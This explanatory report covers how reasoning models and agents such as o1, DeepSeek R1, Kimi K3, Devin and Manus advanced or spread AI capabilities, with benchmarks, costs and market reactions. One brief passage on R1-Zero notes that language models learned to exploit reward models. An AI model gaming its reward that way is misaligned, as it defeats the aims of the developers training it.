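Claude 3 Opus raised the ECI record by at most about one point. OpenAI's o1-preview raised it by almost six points in September 2024 but drew little attention outside the field. That December the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a strong and unusually cheap language model, which also drew little public attention. DeepSeek's next model, R1, was only about as good as o1, which OpenAI was already selling. Yet a week after R1 came out in January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day.

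### What o1 gained from reasoning at length

An ordinary language model starts answering at once and does about the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. It does better on difficult problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write long chains of thought that end in good answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed.

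The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. Until then, developers had mostly improved models by making them bigger and training them on more text, so o1 gave them another way to do so.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest), one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
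| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among humans | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

o1 scored 83% on AIME by majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem. In September customers could use only o1-preview, and the public could not test the model in the last column until December.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had held the ECI record at 130.0 since 20 June 2024. On 12 September, 84 days later, o1-preview took it to 135.9. The full o1 reached ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December, after another 84 days, and scored 142.7. The expected step for each interval depends on which pace one assumes:

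$$6\times\frac{84}{365}\approx 1.4\text{ points}\qquad\qquad 14\times\frac{84}{365}\approx 3.2\text{ points}$$

That summer, an observer could have expected roughly the slower, non-reasoning pace. Even measured against the later pace of 14 points a year, o1-preview's gain of 5.9 points was almost twice the expected gain, and o1's gain of 6.8 points was more than twice. Together they amounted to about two years of progress at the slower pace.

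The improvement varied by task. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Many benchmarks in the index have answers that a program can check, so the index may overstate how much an ordinary user gained. The two releases still clearly advanced the public frontier under the capability-based definition.

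### Rivals' first reasoning models

Other laboratories soon had reasoning models of their own.

| Model | Developer | First available | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

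DeepSeek's preview did about as well as o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. Anyone could use it on the web for up to 50 messages a day, and it showed its reasoning, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's.

These dates don't prove that o1 started the projects. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning method in February 2024, and Google DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof, which solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that July. But o1 showed publicly that the approach worked for a general language model and kept working with more computation. Ten weeks was enough time for a laboratory that already had a good base model and the software to act on this. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this kind of training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough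 for huge gains. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that the main reinforcement-learning run for R1 could have taken seven or eight days.

OpenAI tried to limit what rivals could learn by showing users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the original text. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unedited thoughts. The commercial reason was a good one, because DeepSeek later turned a base model into a competent reasoner by fine-tuning it on a limited number of reasoning examples. Epoch AI thought this might explain OpenAI's secrecy.

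o1 probably sped up DeepSeek and Alibaba by a few months, and Google by less. No schedule from before September 2024 is public, so these are guesses, but they make o1 a likely case of advancing the frontier under both definitions. Most of the response took place inside laboratories. Even OpenAI's next result attracted little attention outside the field. In December 2024 an early version of its o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and 88% with much more computation. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, called this huge technology news that the mainstream press largely failed to report. It has an interest in attention for its own test, but nothing like the January sell-off followed.

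### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek, an affiliate of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 on 26 December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most of its layers, a router picks 8 of 256 small networks called experts, and one more expert handles every token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation but is hard to run efficiently because the chosen experts often sit on different chips that must exchange data. DeepSeek kept the chips calculating while data moved between them. It also compressed the record of earlier text that the model keeps in memory, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to compute with.

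The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of the final training run, assuming that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training for longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

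DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and trial runs comparing architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion, while V3's main run used 2,048. Many people nevertheless compared the cost of that one run with American companies' total annual spending, which is in the billions.

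Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating even the cost of the run. Epoch AI found this implausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so V3 needed about

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx 3.3\times10^{24}\text{ operations}$$

If training took the reported 55 days on 2,048 chips, the chips ran at only about 23% of their arithmetic capacity, so the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Neither calculation is proof, because both rely largely on an unverified amount of training text. As Amodei pointed out, outsiders can check a published model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on.

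V3 took far less compute to train than some well-known models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3, and on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse. But Llama was a compute-heavy model to compare against because it was dense.

Amodei thought V3 cost about what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling fourfold a year, so matching the American models of a year earlier should have cost a quarter as much. He also considered V3 worse than those models by a factor of two, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train.

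Both of Amodei's factors are guesses, and the second is about his own company's product. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO*, a critical reply to his essay, objected that the Sonnet he praised for its coding was the updated version, not the original he described as seven to ten months older than V3. If so, V3 was less far behind than he suggested. Either way, cheaper models of the same quality had been appearing for years. This time, as Amodei emphasised, a Chinese company was the first to release one.

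V3 advanced the frontier for open-weight models but not the overall public frontier, because o1 was already available and DeepSeek claimed only to match GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei said Anthropic had taken notice in December. The $5.576 million figure was also public then, but investors did not react to it for another month.

### R1's training, scores and prices

R1 was already well advanced when V3 came out. DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to write reasoning examples for V3's final training.

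The first complete result was a model called R1-Zero, and DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it trained it. The V3 base model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks each one. For mathematics, it compares the final result with the known solution, and for code it runs tests. An answer also earns a reward for keeping its reasoning between the required markers. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, DeepSeek computes the answer's advantage as

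$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format rewards are all equal. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why the method needs a strong base model, which must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce the success.

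Unlike ChatGPT, R1-Zero was trained without human rankings, a reward model or examples of human reasoning. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because it had seen language models learn to exploit them. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer even though length was not rewarded. The 77.9% figure comes from a revised version of the paper, while the study notes *Reasoning Models* use the first version's figure of 71.0%.

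R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Epoch AI estimated that this training added about $1 million to the cost of V3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a later peer-reviewed account that put the cost of the reinforcement learning at about $294,000.

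DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January under a licence that let anyone use, modify and sell it, and claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". The scores below are DeepSeek's own.

| | R1 | o1 (December version) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.55 | $15.00 |
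| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $60.00 |

DeepSeek reported results for R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on 6. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably a little better overall, because developers tend to publish the tests that suit their own model. R1 therefore did not advance the overall frontier under the capability-based definition, but it brought o1-level reasoning to open-weight models at about 1/27 of OpenAI's price for output.

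The price difference is a poor measure of how much cheaper R1 was to run. Epoch AI attributed most of it to OpenAI's profit margin, since DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to cost. If so, R1 was bad news for companies that sold access to models, but it gave investors much less reason to expect lower demand for chips.

### Which result was the important one

Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and R1 "much less interesting" as engineering, because R1 added a second stage of training that essentially replicated o1. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was writing to defend American restrictions on chip exports to China, so he had reason to present R1 as unremarkable. But Epoch AI also thought that building a good, cheap base model was most of the difficulty, which independently supports his ranking of V3 above R1.

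ARC Prize considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because it showed that a model could learn to reason without people first writing examples. Such examples are slow and expensive to collect, and a developer that doesn't need them can spend more on computation instead. Amodei's essay did not mention R1-Zero, and readers wondered whether he was playing it down or whether leading laboratories already knew that the method worked.

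V3 took more engineering skill, but outsiders probably learned more from R1-Zero. Until January 2025, people outside the leading companies could only speculate about how OpenAI had trained o1. DeepSeek then published a fairly simple method that worked, along with the resulting model. This was mostly confirmation for laboratories that already had a reasoning model, but it could have saved months for those still choosing between more complicated methods.

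None of this explains why the public reacted to R1 and not to V3. Amodei suspected that one of the main reasons was that R1 showed users its reasoning, which he believed no earlier model had done. But DeepSeek's own preview had done so in November, and Google's Flash Thinking in December. Neither caused alarm, so visible reasoning can't have been enough by itself. The low training cost and downloadable weights weren't enough by themselves either, because V3 already had both.

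R1 combined all of these in a free product, and within days DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download charts. Share prices moved only after figures on the app's popularity and analyses by outsiders had circulated. The most likely explanation is that the app's popularity made investors look at DeepSeek's costs for the first time. They found a month-old figure for V3 and attributed it to R1.

### What rivals did about R1

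Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% on Monday 27 January 2025. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* reports that investors had begun to doubt the billions Western technology companies were spending. Meta, which develops models itself, gained 1.9%. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because developers who learn to train more cheaply usually spend the savings on better models. Nvidia's later results support him. According to Taboga, its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

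The Information, a technology news site, reported in late January that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers, some of them to work out how DeepSeek had cut its costs. The report relied on unnamed employees. If the report is accurate, Meta moved research staff because of DeepSeek, but it does not show how much their work sped Meta up.

Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price, promised "much better models" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, four days after Nvidia's fall, but R1 can't have brought that release forward by more than a few days. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and planned to launch it by the end of January, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI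 had finished a version and was "planning to ship in ~a couple of weeks" (Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* reprints his post).

R1 probably did affect how OpenAI offered o3-mini. On 23 January, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get the model, although OpenAI had previously reserved its reasoning models for paying customers. He may have planned this before R1, but a free competitor at the level of o1 was a strong reason to do it. On 6 February, OpenAI also began to show a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning, a change of mind that Altman had credited to R1. Neither decision made a model more capable. OpenAI had originally hidden the reasoning to avoid helping rivals, and showing more of it may have helped them slightly.

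Altman also said in those weeks that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a new strategy (AFP, in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models on 5 August 2025, more than six months after R1. Taboga counts Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models as part of the same American response, but both families began before R1, so OpenAI's change of policy is the better example of a response to it.

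R1's weights and method could have had a larger effect on everyone else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that anyone could now use R1 to turn another sufficiently powerful base model into a reasoning model, and called this a "one-way ratchet" for AI capabilities worldwide. DeepSeek had already done this with six smaller models and rated two of them on a par with OpenAI's o1-mini. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, started a public reproduction called Open-R1 within about a week.

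V3's efficiency techniques may also have saved rivals time, and Amodei's figures allow a rough estimate. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, a technique that makes training $m$ times as efficient is worth

$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln 4}\text{ years}$$

of ordinary progress. A gain of 1.2 times would be worth about seven weeks, and a gain of 2 times would be worth six months. Those are upper limits, because a laboratory that copied DeepSeek's technique might soon have found something equivalent, and the leading laboratories may already have had some of the techniques. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said DeepSeek was level with where OpenAI had been "a number of months ago". He had an obvious reason to say so, but Epoch AI independently put DeepSeek about six months behind.

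Together, V3 and R1 probably sped up the leading American laboratories by between zero and a few weeks, and companies without a reasoning model by up to several months. Under the effect-based definition, R1 therefore advanced the frontier mainly by helping those who were behind it. The stock market alarm was a poor guide to these effects. It came a month after V3, which contained most of the engineering, and it hit chip makers, whose sales went on to grow.

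### Kimi K3, another Chinese model at an ordinary price

Eighteen months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and share prices fell again. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the two episodes in October 2026.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not advance the overall public frontier. Like R1, it was close to the frontier, but it undercut GPT-5.6 Sol by much less than R1 had undercut o1. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

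Even this overstates the saving, because Kimi K3 wrote about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same tests. Running the whole index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two slightly weaker models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, cost $640 and $712. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the models Taboga compared.

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
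|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies lost the most. Taboga interprets R1 as news about the cost of producing AI, which made investors doubt the demand for chips. Kimi K3 was news of one more good supplier at the going price, which mattered most to companies that sold little besides similar models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it. Alibaba also makes open-weight models but lost very little, perhaps because it has large shopping and cloud computing businesses.

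This supports the idea that low cost, more than capability, caused the alarm over R1. But the comparison is incomplete because neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had listed shares in January 2025, so we can't tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Chinese laboratories could have been the biggest losers both times.

Taboga also warns that other news in both periods could have made the falls larger or smaller, so he does not treat them even as upper limits on the effect of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip makers while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The price changes cover one trading day in 2025 and two in 2026. Two episodes are very few, and other researchers have studied share prices and bond yields across many more releases.

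American releases may have helped Moonshot. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models, a technique called distillation. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3, and no court has ruled on the claims. If the accusation is true, selling access to a model can speed up rivals regardless of any fear or publicity its release creates.

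Taboga doubts that distillation can copy everything. A model that imitates a stronger one has seen how to continue from good positions, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it departs from the stronger model's path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance of at least one departure in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

A 1% chance of a departure at each step gives about a 63% chance of at least one over 100 steps. Distillation should therefore work better for exam questions than for long agent tasks. The formula assumes that every departure is harmful, which is too pessimistic. A developer can also follow distillation with its own reinforcement learning to teach the model to recover.

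A few days after Kimi K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which topped the Artificial Analysis index. Google also introduced new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators concluded that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga finds the sequence consistent with this strategy but says that "no public evidence confirms it".

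Nobody trains a leading model in a few days, so Anthropic must have had Opus 5 nearly ready, but that doesn't show it was waiting for a competitor. A company that releases a model every few months almost always has another in testing, as OpenAI had o3-mini in January 2025, and some of those launches will fall in the week after a rival's by chance. Showing that a laboratory held a model back would take something like an internal document saying it had postponed a model that was ready for sale for competitive reasons. If Anthropic did move Opus 5 forward, customers got it sooner, but Kimi K3 did not contribute to its development.

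## Devin, Manus and OpenClaw: agents that drew more response than their models explained

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were new models, but the agents Devin, Manus and OpenClaw, as far as outsiders can tell, relied mainly on models that other companies had already released. Most of what was new about them was in the scaffold, the software around the model. Even so, programmers began an open copy of Devin the day it was announced, Meta agreed to buy the company behind Manus, and OpenAI hired the programmer who wrote OpenClaw.

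### How a scaffold improves an unchanged model

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is software that makes the model an agent. It sends the model a task, runs the command the model replies with, and returns the result so the model can choose its next command. This loop repeats, without changing the model's parameters, until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or money.

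In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton University tested how much such a loop helps on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 problems from popular Python programs. They compared three setups. In the simplest, a search system picked out files that looked relevant and the model had to write its correction in one attempt. The second gave the model a plain Linux command line, and the third used the researchers' own scaffold, also called SWE-agent.

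| Problems solved | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,294 problems, single answer | 1.31% | 3.79% |
| All 2,294 problems, SWE-agent | 12.47% | 10.46% |
| 300 simpler problems, single answer | 2.67% | 4.33% |
| 300 simpler problems, command line | 11.00% | – |
| 300 simpler problems, SWE-agent | 18.00% | 13.00% |

GPT-4 Turbo solved more than nine times as many problems with SWE-agent as it did in a single answer. Claude 3 Opus did much better than GPT-4 Turbo without SWE-agent but worse with it, so a test of bare models can rank them wrongly for agent work. On the 300 simpler problems, GPT-4 Turbo improved by 15 points, about 8 from having a command line and the other 7 from SWE-agent's better interface.

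Much of that interface is mundane. SWE-agent shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and returns no more than 50 search results. It rejects edits that contain basic coding errors, reports the errors to the model, and lets it try again. Removing the editing command lowered the score on the smaller set from 18.0% to 10.3%, and showing whole files lowered it to 12.7%. A badly designed tool could be worse than none. The model scored 15.7% with no special search tool, but 12.0% with one that stepped through results one at a time. With that tool, it tended to look at every result until it had used up its budget.

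Catching mistakes early matters because they build up over a long task, as Taboga argued about distilled models. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake at each of 20 steps. It finishes the task about 36% of the time. If the scaffold catches three out of five of these mistakes, the chance at each step falls to 2% and the model finishes about 67% of the time, although it is no better at writing code.

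On the smaller set, Yang and colleagues spent an average of $1.67 on each problem that GPT-4 Turbo solved with SWE-agent, compared with $0.13 on each problem it solved with a single answer. Some of the improvement therefore comes from using more computation per problem.

### Devin's benchmark score

Cognition, a start-up whose team included gold medallists from programming olympiads, announced Devin on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, claimed in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024) that it could carry out tasks requiring thousands of decisions, train other AI models and do real jobs from the freelance site Upwork. Outsiders had to join a waiting list to try it.

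Cognition's main evidence was Devin's score on SWE-bench. Each problem pairs a description of a bug or missing feature with the change that programmers eventually made, including a test that failed before the change and passed after it. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains that Devin received only the description and a copy of the program, without any later versions that could have revealed the answer. Devin had 45 minutes for each problem. Cognition then ran the tests on Devin's edits and counted a problem as solved only if all of them passed.

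Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen problems, or 13.86%. Claude 2 had the best earlier results, solving 1.96% when a search system chose the files and 4.80% when it was given exactly the files it needed to edit. Devin had to find the files itself, but it could run its code and try again, which Claude 2 could not. Cognition acknowledged that neither earlier figure was strictly comparable.

The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* noted that the comparison left out GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. The omission turned out to matter little, because the Princeton team's single-answer scores for both models were far below Devin's.

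Cognition did not say which models Devin used. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (September 2024) disclosed that the version of Devin sold to customers depended on models the company had trained further on its own data. If that was already true in March, some of Devin's gain came from its models. But SWE-agent reached almost the same score with an ordinary GPT-4 Turbo, so a scaffold alone could have produced most of the gain.

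A few outsiders had access to Devin, so it was not quite a demo-only release. Cognition also published Devin's edits and the code it used to test them, so anyone could rerun the tests, though they couldn't check how Devin had arrived at the edits. Outsiders could still verify more about Devin than viewers could from Google's Gemini video or OpenAI's Sora clips.

### The freelance job and the independent trials

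Cognition's video of Devin completing an Upwork job held up much worse than the benchmark score. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarised the criticism in April 2024, drawing on a programmer's YouTube channel and on the person who had posted the job. The client wanted instructions for running existing models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which mentioned neither the server nor the instructions, and told it to "figure it out", so Devin did a different job from the one the client had posted.

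In the video Devin also found and fixed a bug, but in a file it had written itself. Devin's work took many hours, while the YouTube programmer needed about 30 minutes to do what the client had asked for. 80 Level still considered Devin powerful and thought the presentation had damaged it.

Cognition opened Devin to all paying customers in December 2024, nine months after announcing it. Answer.AI, a research company, then gave it 20 tasks, and *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists the result of each.

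| Kind of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Devin copied data from one office application to another without trouble, and it built a planet tracker for a programmer who gave it instructions from his phone. But it spent more than a day attempting something that the hosting service Railway does not support. One programmer worked with Devin on a feature for several hours before giving up and writing it himself in about 90 minutes. The failures also bothered the team because they were unpredictable, and some occurred on tasks that resembled the early successes.

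An engineer at Liquid AI had similar results. In *Testing Devin* (2024), he reports that Devin completed one of ten tasks and partly completed another, at a cost of $212.

These trials are consistent with the benchmark. SWE-bench mostly tests changes to existing code, and an agent that succeeds at 14% of such tasks has about a 47% chance of failing five in a row. Such an agent can be a large advance on all earlier systems and still waste its users' time. Wu's announcement had encouraged people to expect much more.

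Results with Devin improved, either because the product got better or because its users did. Four months after his first test, the Liquid AI engineer compared it to having three to five interns per engineer (*Thoughts on Devin after four months*, 2025). He had bought a $500-a-month subscription for his own projects, though he still thought AI failed once a task became slightly complex. Anthropic, which supplies models to Cognition and so is not a neutral source, later named Goldman Sachs and Mercedes-Benz among Devin's users.

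### How soon others matched Devin

Two members of Alibaba's Qwen team, Binyuan Hui and Junyang Lin, created an open-source project called OpenDevin on 12 March 2024, the day Cognition announced Devin. Neubig (2025) confirms in *One Year of OpenHands* that Devin inspired it. At first it was only a statement of intent. Robert Brennan, an early contributor, told Hevesi (2024) that he had found a single paragraph promising "We're gonna build Devin, but open source." OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands, had more than 250 contributors after a year.

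SWE-agent, the first open system to come close to Devin's score, was not an imitation of Devin. The Princeton team released it on 2 April 2024, 21 days after Devin, according to noze's *SWE-agent*. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels* reported that it scored 12.29% at release. Anyone could download it, while Devin still had a waiting list. Devin was tested on only 570 problems, so its 13.86% has a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17%, and the two scores were too close to show which agent was better.

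The SWE-agent team had almost certainly started before they heard of Devin. They had built the SWE-bench benchmark, and when they began work on an agent they hoped it would score 6%. In Forward Future's *Revolutionizing Programming with SWE-bench and SWE-agent*, they said they had struggled "for weeks" just to get the agent to edit files correctly. That and the rest of the work would hardly fit into the three weeks between Cognition's announcement and SWE-agent's release.

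Others were working on the same idea. Microsoft's *AutoDev* (2024), a paper from the same month, described agents that could edit, build and test code in a software project. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had presented Copilot Workspace in November 2023 and promised it for 2024, according to GeekWire's *GitHub previews upcoming Copilot Workspace catering to AI-hungry software developers*. The product's preview therefore wasn't necessarily a response to Devin, although GitHub announced it seven weeks after Devin, on 29 April, as SiliconANGLE's *GitHub elevates the generative AI coding experience with Copilot Workspace* (2024) reported.

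By early June, Amazon's coding agent had scored 13.8% on the full benchmark. On 2 June Aider (2024), an open-source programming assistant, reported 18.9% on the same 570 problems that Cognition had used. Aider had deliberately limited its agent features and gave the model no access to the web. Part of its lead came from using a newer model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. Aider passed a problem to Claude 3 Opus when GPT-4o's attempt looked wrong, but GPT-4o alone scored 17.0%.

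Fast copying is usually good evidence that a developer's technical lead was small. But an imitation may also come quickly because the original showed others what to build, in which case the original did speed them up. An independent project that arrives at the same time is better evidence, because its makers got there without help. If SWE-agent would have appeared on 2 April anyway, Devin brought a score of about 13% forward by at most three weeks. The gap could be longer if the Princeton team hurried its release because of Devin, though it could hardly have hurried by much.

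Devin and SWE-agent were also different products, despite their matching benchmark scores. SWE-agent was a research tool, while Devin had a chat interface, its own cloud computer and a sales team. Investors evidently saw value in Devin. Cognition had raised $21 million by the time it announced the product, and less than a year later *Codebreakers* (Shrivastava and Nieva, 2024) put the company's funding at $200 million and its valuation at $2 billion.

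### Manus in March 2025

A year after Devin, the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect drew similar attention with Manus, an agent for general office work. The announcement video of 6 March 2025 showed Manus sorting job applications, looking for property in New York and analysing share prices. It worked on a virtual computer in the cloud, with a browser and a command line, so the user could do something else in the meantime.

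The company behind Manus had not trained a leading model, though some commentators called Manus a second DeepSeek. Within days of its launch, a user asked Manus for the files on its virtual computer and found signs that it ran on Claude. Ji Yichao, the company's chief scientist, confirmed that it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen models, which his team had fine-tuned. Anthropic had released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine months earlier.

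Butterfly Effect advertised Manus's scores on GAIA, a test of general assistants that researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere published in 2023. The test's 466 questions have short factual answers, but finding them takes several steps, such as searching the web, reading a file and doing a calculation. In the original study, people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered about 15%. Manus's best-known competitor in March 2025 was OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

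| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI deep research, one attempt | OpenAI deep research, most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 86.5% | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| 3 (hardest) | 57.7% | 47.6% | 58.0% |

The companies reported these figures themselves. Butterfly Effect compared Manus with a single attempt by deep research, which is a fair comparison for customers, who would not pay for 64 attempts. Manus led at every level, by a wide margin on two. Its main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was a much weaker reasoner than the version of o3 that deep research ran on, so Manus's scaffold and fine-tuned models made up for the difference. This was a real gain in agent capability, though only on one benchmark.

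Few people could test Manus at first because it was available by invitation only. The company said that fewer than 1% of the people on its waiting list had received an invitation code, and resellers in China asked thousands of yuan for one. Everyone else could only watch recordings of finished tasks until Manus opened to the public in May 2025.

Manus invitation codes were scarce, which gave programmers a reason to build their own version. Members of the team behind MetaGPT, an open-source agent framework, published OpenManus within about a day and said the first prototype had taken three hours. Another group, CAMEL-AI, released an agent called OWL that week and reported an average of 58% on GAIA, which was below Manus and only slightly better than the 55% that Hugging Face had reached in February with an open imitation of deep research. On 2 April, 27 days after Manus was announced, the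 start-up Genspark claimed to have overtaken it, with 87.8% on GAIA's easiest level.

OpenManus combined a model anyone could rent, an open-source tool for controlling a browser, and a well-known loop, which shows that the parts were already available. It does not show that Manus was only three hours ahead, because building a prototype that can open a browser is much easier than building one that finishes most of its tasks. OWL's lower score suggests that Butterfly Effect's months of adjustments helped. If Genspark's figure is accurate, Manus's lead was about a month.

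Chinese companies responded with products. Alibaba's Qwen team announced a partnership with Manus on 11 March. Zhipu AI presented a free research agent at the end of March, and in April ByteDance began testing Coze Space and Baidu launched an agent app called Xinxiang. Zhipu and ByteDance both had earlier work to build on. In October 2024 Zhipu had shown an agent that operated a phone, and ByteDance already had a platform for building chatbots. Manus probably caused some of these launches to happen weeks or a few months earlier, but no schedule from before March 2025 is public.

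The American companies had mostly moved before Manus. Anthropic had offered a model that could operate a computer since October 2024, and OpenAI had released its browsing agent Operator in January 2025 and deep research in February. In July, OpenAI combined Operator and deep research in ChatGPT agent. Manus may have confirmed that customers wanted one agent for everything, but combining the two products was probably OpenAI's simplest next step anyway.

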